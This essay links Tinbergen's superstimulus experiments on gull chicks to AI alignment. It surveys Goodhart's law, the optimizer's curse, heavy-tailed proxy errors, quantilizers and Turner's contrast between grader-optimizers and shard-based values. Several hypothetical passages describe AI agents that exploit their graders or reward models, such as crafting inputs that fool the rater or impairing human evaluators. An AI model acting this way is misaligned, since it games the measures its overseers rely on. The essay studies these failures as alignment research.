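# Superstimuli and search: whether an agent's care goes wrong by reacting or by optimizing

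## What a superstimulus is, and the difference between reacting and searching

A superstimulus, which biologists also call a supernormal stimulus, is an object that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural thing the response evolved for. In a standard example, herring gull chicks peck more at a striped red rod than at a parent's bill. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a study of jellyfish lures, cites the classic finding that some adult birds prefer to sit on a gigantic cube-shaped "egg" of the wrong colour. Other writers have applied the idea to people, usually with junk food and pornography as examples, and more recently to artificial intelligence.

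The argument about AI is similar. Suppose a powerful AI comes to care about humans, or about something close to humans. It has to recognize them by some internal idea of what a human is. If it then searches for whatever fits that idea best, it may settle on something that no person would call human, much as the gull chick settles on the rod. An important difference is that the chick doesn't search, but only pecks at what is in front of it.

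### Tinbergen's gulls

Nikolaas Tinbergen was a Dutch zoologist who helped found ethology, the study of how animals behave in their natural surroundings. His most famous experiments concern how herring gull chicks beg for food. An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. The chick pecks at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. In the related yellow-legged gull, parents' feeding rates closely follow the number of pecks, according to *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication*.

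Tinbergen wanted to know exactly what the chick responds to. He made models of gull heads, held them in front of young chicks and compared how many pecks each model drew. Some models had no patch, or had it in a different place or colour. Others had a different head shape, or were a bill with no head.

Biologists still use versions of this method. In the yellow-legged gull study, the researchers took a one-day-old chick from its nest and kept it under a cloth until it was calm. They played three recorded calls of the kind a parent makes when it brings food, then lifted the cloth and nodded a dummy head close to the chick. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman used coloured cardboard models. One series had a standard bill, a more pointed one, a rounder one, a very short one and an extremely long and thin one. Hailman included the long thin bill because Tinbergen and Perdeck had reported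 in 1950 that herring gull chicks pecked more at such a bill than at a normal one.

The chicks responded to surprisingly few of the gull's features. The main conclusion, as Collias and Collias summarize it, is that the sight of the red spot on the yellow bill sets off the feeding response. Macmillan's textbook page *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* reports that a pencil with a red eraser drew more pecking than an accurate model of a gull's head without the red dot. Ethologists call the few features that an innate response depends on "sign stimuli". According to the textbook, these are simple because genes probably could not specify how to recognize anything as complicated as a whole gull.

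If a response depends on a few features, an experimenter can exaggerate them. The best-known example is a long, thin, red rod with three white stripes near the tip. It has no head, eyes or yellow bill, yet gull chicks pecked at it more often than at a parent's bill.

Tinbergen's gull experiments were less tidy than textbooks suggest. He tested red, black, blue, white and yellow patches, but he presented the natural red one much more often than the rest, and his original data seemed to show chicks favouring other colours. According to a news report quoted in the photo diary *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, Tinbergen attributed this in 1949 to habituation, because the chicks had seen the red patch so often that they stopped pecking at it. He ran another experiment with red and black presented equally often, found that the chicks preferred red, and used that result to work out a correction for the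 old data. By the time of his 1951 and 1953 books, according to the same report, he had stopped mentioning the correction. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that Tinbergen left his original data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden, and that they eventually reached ten Cate. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) then reran the beak-patch experiments in *Tinbergen revisited*.

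The flaw concerns the colour of the patch, which is a separate matter from the comparison between the rod and the bill. But newly hatched chicks peck at a wide range of objects and then adjust quickly with experience, so a fixed template that responds to red dots is too simple a model even for a gull.

For the argument about AI, it matters that the chick preferred the rod but did not design it or go looking for a redder one. Tinbergen and Perdeck designed it by trying out models and seeing which ones drew more pecks. Without experimenters, a chick in its nest meets its parents, its siblings and some grass, and a crude rule about red things on bills gets it fed.

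### Three ways to end up with a dog

Some vocabulary helps here, and a person who loves dogs can supply all of it.

The person's love is for dogs, living animals that can be healthy or ill, content or frightened. These animals are the *care target*. The person has no direct access to what makes an animal a dog or to how it is faring, and relies on an internal representation, built up over years, that responds to fur, big eyes, a wagging tail, and a head on the knee. This representation is the person's *concept* of a dog. It both picks out which things are dogs and grades how appealing they are.

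Concepts differ in *richness*, meaning how many features of the real target they cover, and how accurately, on ordinary cases. A toddler may greet anything furry on four legs, while a vet notices the limp, the cloudy eye and the tail that wags from nerves. The restriction to ordinary cases matters because the vet acquired that accuracy on dogs that exist. The vet's accuracy on those dogs is good evidence about how well the vet will judge the next dog, but much weaker evidence about how the vet would react to an object unlike anything a vet has examined.

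The last term, *maximal satisfier*, means the candidate within reach that scores highest on the concept. It depends on which candidates are within reach as much as on the concept. If the person is choosing among twenty dogs in a shelter, the maximal satisfier is certainly a dog. If the candidates include everything that genetic engineering or robotics could produce, it may be something else, even though the person's concept is the same.

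Now suppose our dog lover meets a dog in the park. The dog is there because a neighbour walks it at that hour, not because anyone searched for it, and the dog lover applies a concept to what turns up. This *passive responsiveness* can lead to mistakes, such as taking a fox for a dog at dusk. But how often they occur depends on which animals happen to be in the park, and no process makes them more frequent or more extreme.

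Next, suppose the person buys a dog from a breeder who, over many generations, has compared litters and kept the puppies that buyers found most appealing. The buyer still looks at an animal and responds to it, as in the park, but now someone else has selected that animal by searching against the buyer's concept, which we can call *outside search*. If big eyes and a flat face move buyers more than sound breathing does, the search will favor those traits whether or not the breeder means any harm, and real breeds offer plenty of evidence of this.

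In Tinbergen and Perdeck's experiment, the researchers played the breeder's role. The outsider can also be a process without a mind. The jellyfish in the fluorescent-protein study carries glowing lures that attract young rockfish, and the strength of the fish's reaction is consistent with a supernormal stimulus. If the lures are one, they arose through natural selection among variants.

Finally, suppose the dog lover sets out to build the most lovable dog possible, with a large budget and few constraints. They generate designs, grade each one by how strongly it appeals to them, keep the best and try again. This is *self-search*. It resembles the breeder's work, but the same person now both searches and judges, so they lose the buyer's remaining protection, which was to walk away from a seller with other motives. But someone who runs their own search can also decide how to run it. The dog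 lover might stop early, ask a vet, or find the whole project faintly repellent, and most people who love dogs have never wanted to start one.

That last observation may mean that caring about something does not involve wanting whatever would satisfy that care the most. Or it may mean that people are unable to get it, and that an agent with far more power would behave differently.

### How the question arose for AI

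Both conclusions appear in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk has taken place. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, had argued in a post called *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that an AI will not automatically come to value the flourishing of other kinds of minds.

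Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI with human feedback, granted the thesis but objected to a claim he thought it implied, that an AI in control would care so little about people that it would use them for raw material. He pointed out that humans spend well over a millionth of their resources on the preferences of creatures too weak to demand anything, and that a trillionth of an AI's resources might be enough to let humanity carry on. He also anticipated the superstimulus worry and denied that it describes people. He wrote that we care a little about actual cows getting what they want. If we only liked how cows look, "highly optimized cow-shaped objects" could satisfy us better.

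Soares doubted that this kind of concern is a single, natural thing. There are many ways to "care" about the "preferences" of "weak agents", and he expected that most of them, taken to the extreme, would not leave people around. The exchange shifted him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep existing humans but warp them in some direction it prefers.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, put the point in terms of superstimuli in comments that *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* reprints alongside Christiano's and Soares's. He doubted that an AI would have the concept of kindness to begin with, and even if it did, he did not expect the concept to be "robust to cosmic levels of optimization pressure". He expected an AI that was considerate towards something human-like to take "some superstimuli-human-ideal as a reference point", which the AI would consider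 a better thing to be kind to than the humans who exist. For a language model, this ideal might be a thought process far better suited to producing internet text than any person's, though he called that example very speculative. Habryka would count few such beings as human, though the AI might well do so.

The remark conflates two processes that can occur separately. In the first, the AI's concept changes as the AI thinks. Habryka compares this to what happened with gods. People once cared about them a great deal, but as they learned more about the world, the concept stopped seeming to refer to anything. In the second, the concept stays the same and the AI finds whatever scores highest on it. Only this second process has the same structure as the gull experiment. Habryka's comments rely on both, and much of his later exchange with Christiano is about the first, including whether kindness,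 on reflection, would still favour existing beings over possible ones.

One participant replied that agents who can foresee a horrifying result from optimizing themselves will not go through with it, and that an AI that starts with any kindness would steer towards something recognizably kind. Habryka answered that the process only has to look horrifying to us and need not feel that way to the agent. This is a fair answer for superstimuli, since a chick that pecks at a striped rod shows no sign of suspecting a mistake. But a chick has very little else to go on. An agent that knows about superstimuli, and knows that its own concept is imprecise, has at least some reason to distrust a candidate that scores far above everything it has ever met.

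Another participant questioned where the heavy optimization would come from. On this view, an agent's values consist of many learned influences on its decisions, which the commenter calls "shards". They steer the agent without trying to maximize their own output or searching for inputs that would fool them. A shard for respecting the wishes of weak agents would favour plans that respect those wishes, rather than the plans that activate the shard most strongly. The commenter compared this to people: "A nice person isn't being maximally nice, nor do they wish to be". The commenter conceded that strong optimization over an AI's concepts could become a worry later in its development, and added that different kinds of optimization raise different problems.

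Habryka expects a powerful AI to end up designing, as in the workshop of the dog example, while the reply describes it as reacting, as in the park. This disagreement leaves two questions open.

If search is the source of the danger, an AI that merely responded to the people it met would do limited harm, even with a fairly crude concept of them. The concern would then be who runs a search against that concept, including the AI itself. If search is not the source, a crude concept would be dangerous on its own, and it would matter much less whether the AI resembled the neighbour in the park or the builder in the workshop.

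It is unclear how well a rich concept protects an agent that searches. Habryka grants that an AI at something like human ability might share roughly our concept of kindness, but he still expects it to fail under enough pressure, so on his view accuracy about ordinary people helps little. A rich concept might help more than that. A vet who set out to build the most lovable dog would surely do better than a toddler, because the vet would reject many designs that the toddler would hug. Even so, the vet's winning design might not be a dog, depending on how many designs the vet gets to try.

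## How selection turns small errors in a concept into large ones

A simple model shows what happens to the vet who sets out to build the most lovable dog. Write *V* for the true value of a design, meaning how good a dog it would really be, and *e* for the error the vet's concept makes on that design. The concept's score is then

U = V + e

The vet sees only U. Suppose the errors are as likely to be positive as negative and average out to zero.

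An agent that only responds to what it meets encounters candidates more or less at random. It overrates some and underrates others, and over many encounters the errors cancel. They don't cancel for an agent that compares *n* candidates and takes the top scorer, because a candidate can reach the top by being very good or by being badly overrated. The winner is usually somewhat good and somewhat overrated.

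Suppose V and e are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Because V and e have the same spread, a score of any given size is on average half value and half error, so the winner's expected error is half the expected top score. This expected error is about 1.09 for 10 candidates, 2.29 for 1,000, and 3.44 for 1,000,000. The winner's expected true value rises by the same amounts.

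So the vet gets a dog that is worth much less than its score, but is still far better than a random one. With a perfect concept, the vet would have found designs worth 1.54, 3.24 and 4.86. The errors make the result about 30% worse than that at every size of search, but searching more always improves it.

The arithmetic is the same no matter who compares the options. If a breeder tests a thousand variants against a buyer's concept, *n* is a thousand, even though the buyer looks at only one puppy.

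### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the gap between the winner's score and its true value the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with a standard normal error and picks the highest. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

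If the options' true values differ, the analyst often picks the best one because it is better, and the disappointment shrinks. The original paper overstated how quickly it shrinks because of a mistake in its simulation. For true values separated by one unit, a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. In that case, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

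The standard remedy is to discount high estimates. Someone who knows how widely true values and errors vary can work out the expected true value behind each score, which in the normal example is half the score. Discounting removes the disappointment but doesn't change the choice, since the same candidate still ranks first when every score is halved.

Discounting does change the choice when some estimates are much less reliable than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital about an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten.

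The vet's judgement is least reliable on strange designs, and a search that uses the scores without allowing for error will tend to favour those designs.

### Errors with heavy tails

Large errors are unusually rare when errors are normally distributed. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa point out in their 2023 post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that a normal draw at least four standard deviations above average has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above. A very high score is therefore most likely to come from a fairly large value combined with a fairly large error.

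Many real quantities, such as financial returns, have *heavy tails*. The probability of a draw falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the draw gets more extreme, so enormous draws are rare but do occur. If errors have heavy tails, a very high score most likely comes from a single enormous error and has little to do with the candidate's true value.

The difference can be hard to see in ordinary cases. Suppose the errors follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed curve that looks much like a normal one near the middle. Half of these errors are smaller than 0.76 in size, compared with 0.67 for normal errors. The table below gives approximate expected results if true values are still standard normal.

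| Candidates compared | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's error, normal errors | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed errors | Winner's error, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.35 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0.03 | 140 |

A random candidate has an expected true value of zero. With heavy-tailed errors, a small search selects a candidate whose expected true value is clearly above zero, but a search through a million candidates selects one whose expected true value is almost zero.

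Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people start aiming at it. Their model of search accepts any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold *t*, and then raises the threshold without limit. The expected true value of an accepted candidate falls back to the overall average if four conditions hold:

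- True value and error are independent.
- True value has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. Roughly, if two such errors add up to something huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge.
- The tail of true value is thinner than the tail of the error by more than a linear factor. Formally, t^p × P(V > t) / P(e > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

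They also proved a converse for errors that are independent of true value and have a tail so thin that P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for a normal curve. If true value has a finite average and no upper limit, the expected true value of an accepted candidate then grows without limit as selection gets stricter. The outcome can also be good with heavy-tailed errors if true value has an even heavier tail, because very high scores then come almost entirely from high true value. The value of possible futures may well be heavy-tailed, but Thomas and Kwa say they don't know whether it is.

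One reader objected to the word "catastrophic", since a result no worse than average leaves you where you began. The reply under the post was that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that selection can't push expected value below average when error and value are independent. The reply added that an average outcome may still be terrible, depending on what the average covers. This matters a lot for the dog example, because the average animal in a shelter is a perfectly good dog, while the average thing a workshop could assemble is probably not alive.

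Discounting helps more when errors are heavy-tailed than when they are normal. In the heavy-tailed example, the expected true value peaks at about 1, for scores of around 3, and declines for higher scores. An agent that knew the shape of its own errors would therefore choose a candidate scoring 3 over one scoring 140. In this example, that is how suspicious of high scores an agent who knows about superstimuli ought to be.

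But the agent has to know that shape, and a wide search also selects for mistakes in what the agent believes about its errors. Arbital illustrates this with an AI that is unsure what humans value and avoids options it is unsure about. Suppose its designers define human values by reference to human brains but get the definition slightly wrong. While the AI knows little about brains, it stays cautious and listens when people object. Later it scans a brain, applies the definition, and concludes that it should give people heroin, because that is what brains "maximally want". It is no longer uncertain, so it stops being cautious, even though the definition is still wrong.

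It is hard to say how often real errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues studied two open reward models, networks trained to score a chatbot's answers roughly as a person would. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, the scores looked close to normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. The researchers then searched automatically for high-scoring strings, and the best one scored only about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the language model's texts. This suggests light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

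Other researchers have found that quality falls when a system optimizes too hard against small reward models, even though light-tailed error should have made harder optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error and true value are not independent.

### What a richer concept changes

In the normal model, a richer concept has errors with a smaller spread. Suppose a toddler's errors have a standard deviation of 2, a vet's have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each picks the best of a million designs. The toddler's pick has an expected true value of about 2.2 and an expected error of 8.7, compared with about 4.4 and 1.1 for the vet's. If the normal model were complete, making the concept richer would solve most of the problem.

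Suppose a second vet's concept is perfect except that it overrates one design in every 100,000 by 20 points. The standard deviation of its errors is only about 0.06, so by the usual measure this vet is far better than the first. Choosing among a thousand designs, the second vet does almost as well as possible, with an expected true value of about 3.2. But a million designs will include around ten overrated ones, and the vet will almost certainly choose one of them. The expected true value of the chosen design then drops to about 1.5, which is worse than the toddler's.

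This flaw would be hard to find by testing the second vet on ordinary dogs. A test on a thousand random cases has only a 1% chance of including one that the vet gets wrong. A vet who treats whatever animals come in has the same small chance of meeting such a case among a thousand patients, and would then overrate one dog. The same concept is nearly harmless in passive use but fails badly in a large search.

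The second vet's trouble fades as the search grows, provided no error exceeds 20 points. A search through a hundred million designs will then find about a thousand overrated ones, and the best of those is worth about 3.2. The damage lasts only if there are even larger errors further out, as there are with a heavy tail. So a richer concept protects a searcher to the extent that it removes or limits the rare, large errors, and accuracy on familiar cases is only weak evidence that it does.

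The effect of errors also depends on which candidates they fall on. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where true value is standard normal and the score is exact for every candidate more than one unit from average, good or bad. Only the middling candidates get a noisy score, with a standard deviation of 2. A large enough search will end up with a middling candidate, because only those can be overrated. If the same noise affected every candidate independently, the winner's true value would keep rising as the search grew. A concept that recognized human flourishing perfectly could fail in this way if it sometimes gave enormous scores to something mediocre.

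### When search leaves familiar ground

Most of the results so far rely on the assumption that error is independent of true value, which is implausible for a superstimulus. The striped rod scores highly because red, thinness and contrast go together with a parent's bill in a nest but not in an experimenter's hand, so the error is systematic rather than random.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate the two situations in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. The normal and heavy-tailed examples are both regressional. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Their taxonomy also covers cases where an intervention breaks the causal link between measure and goal, or where another agent exploits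 the measure, as a breeder might.

Extremal failures can have two causes. The first is that the learned rule was only an approximation. A straight line may fit a curve closely over the observed range and miss it badly further out. The second is that the world works differently in the new region. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which increases with height in one pattern near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Measurements near the ground, however careful, would not reveal the second pattern.

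A comment under Thomas and Kwa's post applies this to human beings. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with many more lifeless copies of people than actual people. The commenter doesn't expect errors like this to behave at all like independent noise. I think this is the most serious limit on using the theorems to understand superstimuli, and Kwa and Thomas largely accept it. One of their replies says that the extremal case is probably more important overall, but that they couldn't find a simple assumption for modeling it.

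Extremal failure can also leave the searcher worse off than at the start, which independent noise cannot do on average. Another commenter, on a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives an example. Someone's well-being is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so they have never noticed that it matters and they maximize x. At the start x is 2 and well-being is 22. Raising x to 10 brings well-being to 30. But x and y share resources that limit their sum to 20, so from then on every gain in x lowers y by the same amount. When x reaches 20, y is zero and well-being is 20, less than the original 22.

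Yudkowsky calls this family of problems *Goodhart's curse*, a combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. A powerful agent that optimizes a stand-in for our values will tend to find the places where the stand-in most exceeds them, even if the agent has no ill will. A more powerful agent searches a larger space, so it can reach smaller flaws. According to Arbital, nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse, and picking the highest score still works very well in the example with normal distributions.

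Armstrong's own post, *All I know is Goodhart*, considers an agent that knows only that its measure differs from the true goal. If every possible difference is as likely as its opposite, the differences cancel out, and the agent's best policy is still to maximize the measure. So the fact that a measure is a proxy is not by itself a reason to avoid maximizing it.

Armstrong argues that maximizing is bad because of something else we know about our goals. If a factory should make nails but its agent maximizes the number of straight pieces of metal, we expect vast quantities of metal and very few nails. The same agent would do very well by a mirror-image goal, twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. Nobody has that goal, so the possible gain under it doesn't cancel the loss under the real one. Armstrong suggests telling the agent that maximizing its measure would do worse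 by the true goal than some default policy, which rules out many candidate goals and changes what the agent should do. A commenter replied that this is very little information, and that the agent may find a different policy that exploits the measure in another way.

Theoretical work in 2025 has tried to drop the independence assumption. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi that sort the outcomes of optimization into three regimes. In the "benign" regime, the true goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy between goal and measure, and optimization stays useful. In the "weak" regime, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero as the discrepancy's tail gets heavier. In the "strong" regime, the correlation turns negative, and further optimization lowers the true goal,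 in some cases without limit.

The proofs cover particular families of distributions, but Maier and colleagues also argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a measure of human preferences can go wrong along so many dimensions. This is a judgement about AI systems that the theorems don't establish. Their more modest point is that someone who can't write down the true goal also can't measure the tail of the discrepancy, and so can't calculate in advance where to stop. That seems only partly right to me, but it is hard to dismiss.

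### Quantilizers

If the danger grows with the amount of search, an agent might search less. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this idea precise with the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer.

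The heavy-tailed example shows that moderate selection can work better than either extreme. The expected true value is zero for a random pick, about 0.9 for a random pick from the top tenth, about 0.6 for one from the top hundredth, and 0.03 for the best of a million. If the errors are normal, picking from the top tenth does much worse than taking the best of a million, with an expected true value of 1.24 rather than 3.44.

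Taylor's main guarantee needs no assumption about tails. Suppose each action *a* has a hidden harm c(a), which is zero or more and which the score leaves out. Let γ(a) be the action's probability under the base distribution. Keeping only the top fraction q can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q, so

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. The expected harm of a quantilizer that uses the top 10% is therefore at most 10 times that of ordinary behaviour, and for one that uses the top 1% it is at most 100 times. *When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's further result that no other strategy gets a higher expected score under the same cap on how much it may multiply any action's probability.

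Developers of language models commonly use a looser restraint, a penalty on the model's KL divergence from a base model, which measures how far its distribution of behaviour has moved. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty fails to contain heavy-tailed errors. In the example above, errors larger than 1,000 occur about once in a billion draws. A policy that makes them occur once in a thousand draws raises its average score by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of only about 0.014. Targeting even rarer and larger errors achieves the same gain with a smaller penalty. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make errors larger than 1,000 at most ten times as common, or about one in a hundred million draws.

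The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is fairly safe, and MIRI's summary acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of distribution. If the distribution consists of what people ordinarily do, a quantilizer will rarely do anything that people couldn't. But if it covers everything a workshop could build, the top tenth may consist largely of superstimuli, and a bound of ten times the base harm offers little protection when the base harm is enormous.

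Repetition also weakens the guarantee. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, probably because the increases in probability multiply. With q = 0.1, each choice can make an action up to ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so ten choices in a row can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely.

The bound also assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only be harmful. *When to use quantilization* considers the case where the omitted part can be hugely good or hugely bad. Ordinary behaviour might then be acceptable on average only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and selecting the top-scoring actions could keep the harms and lose the benefits. Only pure imitation has a guarantee in that case.

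A more recent result supports a restraint between these two. According to a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Cassidy Laidlaw proved in a 2025 paper that the gap between measured and true reward stays bounded if the two rewards correlate well enough under a reference policy and the new policy stays close to the reference policy in chi-squared divergence. This measure penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outcomes much more heavily than KL divergence does. The comment adds that the new policy can't make any outcome exponentially more likely than the reference policy does, so the method will probably help only where the reference policy is already capable.

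## Whether an agent that cares would search against its own concept

A quantilizer restrains an agent that ranks its options by score. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks nobody needs to build that kind of agent. In three essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, Turner argued that an agent can care about something without trying to maximize its own rating of it. The last essay, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), adds that the concept behind such care doesn't need to be flawless, because the agent isn't looking for its flaws.

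If that is right, a lack of money and tools is not the only reason the dog lover never wanted to build the most lovable dog possible. Most caring doesn't include a desire to create the most appealing possible version of what one cares about, and an AI's might not either.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Suppose some engineers want an AI to make as many diamonds as it can. One common design pairs an *actor*, which proposes plans, with a *grader*, which estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The engineers train the actor until its goal is to find plans that the grader rates highly.

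Turner calls this *grader-optimization*. The agent mainly wants a high rating from the grader. It wants diamonds only because making them is one way to get a high rating. If another plan would get a higher rating by confusing the grader, the agent prefers that plan.

Someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother this afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a rating to have fun. That person would be a grader-optimizer only if their whole aim were to find the plan that sounds most fun, whether or not any fun followed. Training an AI with grades doesn't have to produce a grader-optimizer either, since an AI that gets a reward whenever it touches a diamond may come to want diamonds. A grader-optimizer also doesn't have to tamper with a real grader. It could look for the plan that Albert Einstein would rate highest after thinking about it for a while, and some plans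 could still fool him.

Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. In one version, she makes him care intensely about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and he is *evaluation-child*. In the other, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and he is *value-child*.

At first the two boys behave alike. Evaluation-child scores each plan with a mental model of his mother, which usually gives it an 8 or a 9. Then he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher, and that plans involving the gym teacher score slightly higher, so he studies a little less and hangs around the gym. Once he is far smarter than she is, he works out how the model computes its scores. He finds that it returns ten million if he scribbles a certain string of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left,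 so he no longer has any reason to study.

Value-child makes plans too. Turner imagines him arriving at school, where his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in his maths class. He would learn less, and he now cares about that, so he finds an excuse to walk away. He would rate this plan highly if asked, but he reached it by thinking about the maths class, not about ratings.

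### The plan that most activates a concept of diamonds

Evaluation-child has a poor judge, since the judgment of a mother with a crush is a poor substitute for a rich concept of hard work. But Turner and Baker argue that even a better judge would not save an agent that considers every possible plan.

If checking one more everyday plan takes no extra effort, an agent has no reason to refuse, because it can always ignore the plan. Searching every possible plan can go wrong. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each step and plans a hundred steps ahead has 10^100 plans to choose from, and some of them consist of steps that disturb whoever or whatever does the rating. An agent that picks the highest-rated of all plans has to rate those as well, and it fails if even one of them outscores the best honest plan.

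Turner and Baker consider several ways of rating diamond plans. Enhanced humans could spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce, but some plan would impair them all and make them write down an enormous number. A formula could instead count the diamond crystals in a simulated world a hundred years from now. The highest-rated plan might then produce a large number of diamonds only at that moment, exploit a mistake in the simulation, or produce something that meets the formula's definition of a diamond crystal but isn't one.

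The last case matters most for superstimuli. The agent has a human-like abstraction of diamonds and a "diamond shard", a learned influence on its decisions that fires more strongly the more diamonds the agent expects to have. The agent rates each plan by how strongly the shard fires and picks the highest-rated one. But the shard fires according to how well the imagined objects match the abstraction, so the chosen plan makes whatever objects activate the abstraction most strongly. Presumably these aren't diamonds, and they relate to diamonds as the striped rod does to a gull's bill.

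This agent could sort the contents of a jeweller's shop as well as a person, but it still ends up with the wrong objects. It would be hard to make a stronger case that a rich concept does not protect a maximizer.

This argument is not a demonstration, because it assumes that inputs of this kind exist, that some plan can bring them about, and that the agent searches widely enough to find that plan. If the grader's errors have thin tails and are independent of true value, a wider search keeps finding better candidates. Turner doubted that real graders would meet these conditions, and was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against intelligences at the actor's level. He was still about 90% confident for a grader reasonably smarter than the actor.

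Making the goal simpler doesn't seem to help. Turner and Baker expect a superintelligent actor to exploit a grader even for petting dogs, planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe, if it searches over a large range of real-world plans. One reader found an exception, a grader that gives a 1 to sitting in a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and a 0 to everything else. This grader can't be exploited, but it is useful only to someone who already knows the plan they want.

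### Values that steer the search

Turner bases his positive claim on the idea that values are made of shards. In the last essay, a person who values candy may have thousands of small rules, built up by rewards over a lifetime. One rule makes them reach for candy they can see, another makes getting candy a subgoal when they are hungry, low on sugar and already near a shop, and another makes their mouth water when they hear the word "candy".

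A person still values candy if you delete the mouth-watering rule. Errors in a maximizer's grader matter much more, because one wrong rating can decide the outcome. On this picture, "maximize my candy value" is a type error, an operation applied to the wrong kind of thing. The rules influence decisions, but they may never produce a number that anyone could maximize. Turner is fairly sure that no part of a human brain would give good results if someone optimized it as hard as possible.

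An agent still has to decide what to think about, and a clever one could think about almost anything. Turner replies that the agent's values guide this decision as they do any other. For example, an AI that values diamonds could look for plans by simulating malign superintelligences, or it could work on its methods for synthesizing diamonds. One of the simulated superintelligences might talk it into a worthless plan. The AI predicts that the simulations would lead to fewer diamonds, so it works on synthesis.

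Vivek Hebbar, whose comment the essay quotes, gives a more compact version. Let E(p) be the agent's rating of a plan p, and U(p) the rating it would give under some ideal standard. One plan open to the agent is

p* = "search widely, then do whatever E rates highest"

The agent can use its evaluator E to rate p*, the plan of searching for whatever maximizes E, as it would any other plan. If it knows that some plans have a high E and a low U, it expects p* to find one. E(p*) is therefore low, and the agent doesn't run the search.

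This elegant argument gives a reason why an agent that knows about superstimuli should be suspicious. Turner liked it but did not accept U as a description of how people work, and thought that human values are shards "all the way down" with no ideal standard behind them. Without U, however, it is unclear what makes a high rating an error. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised this question about the whole series, arguing that it makes no sense to describe an agent as avoiding errors in its values if it has no view about whether they could be mistaken.

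Shah also had a more practical objection, to Turner's code sketch of how value-child might plan. In the sketch, the agent starts with a plan to do nothing. Its world model generates five modifications, and the agent predicts their consequences and adopts one that its diamond shard rates above the current plan. It repeats this until no modification rates higher than the current plan. In a comment on the essay, Shah called the result "a bog-standard consequentialist", since the loop seemed to serve only to raise the shard's rating of the plan.

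Turner answered that the difference lies in where the suggestions come from. An agent that earned its past rewards by making diamonds has learned to think up plans about diamonds, while one that earned them by getting high outputs from a grader has learned to think up plans such as studying how the grader works. Similarly, an animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans, as well as judging plans differently. Turner admitted to having no satisfactory general definition of a grader-optimizer. Shah replied that the design's safety then depends on the agent's reward history, which Turner's contrast between the two kinds of motivation had left out.

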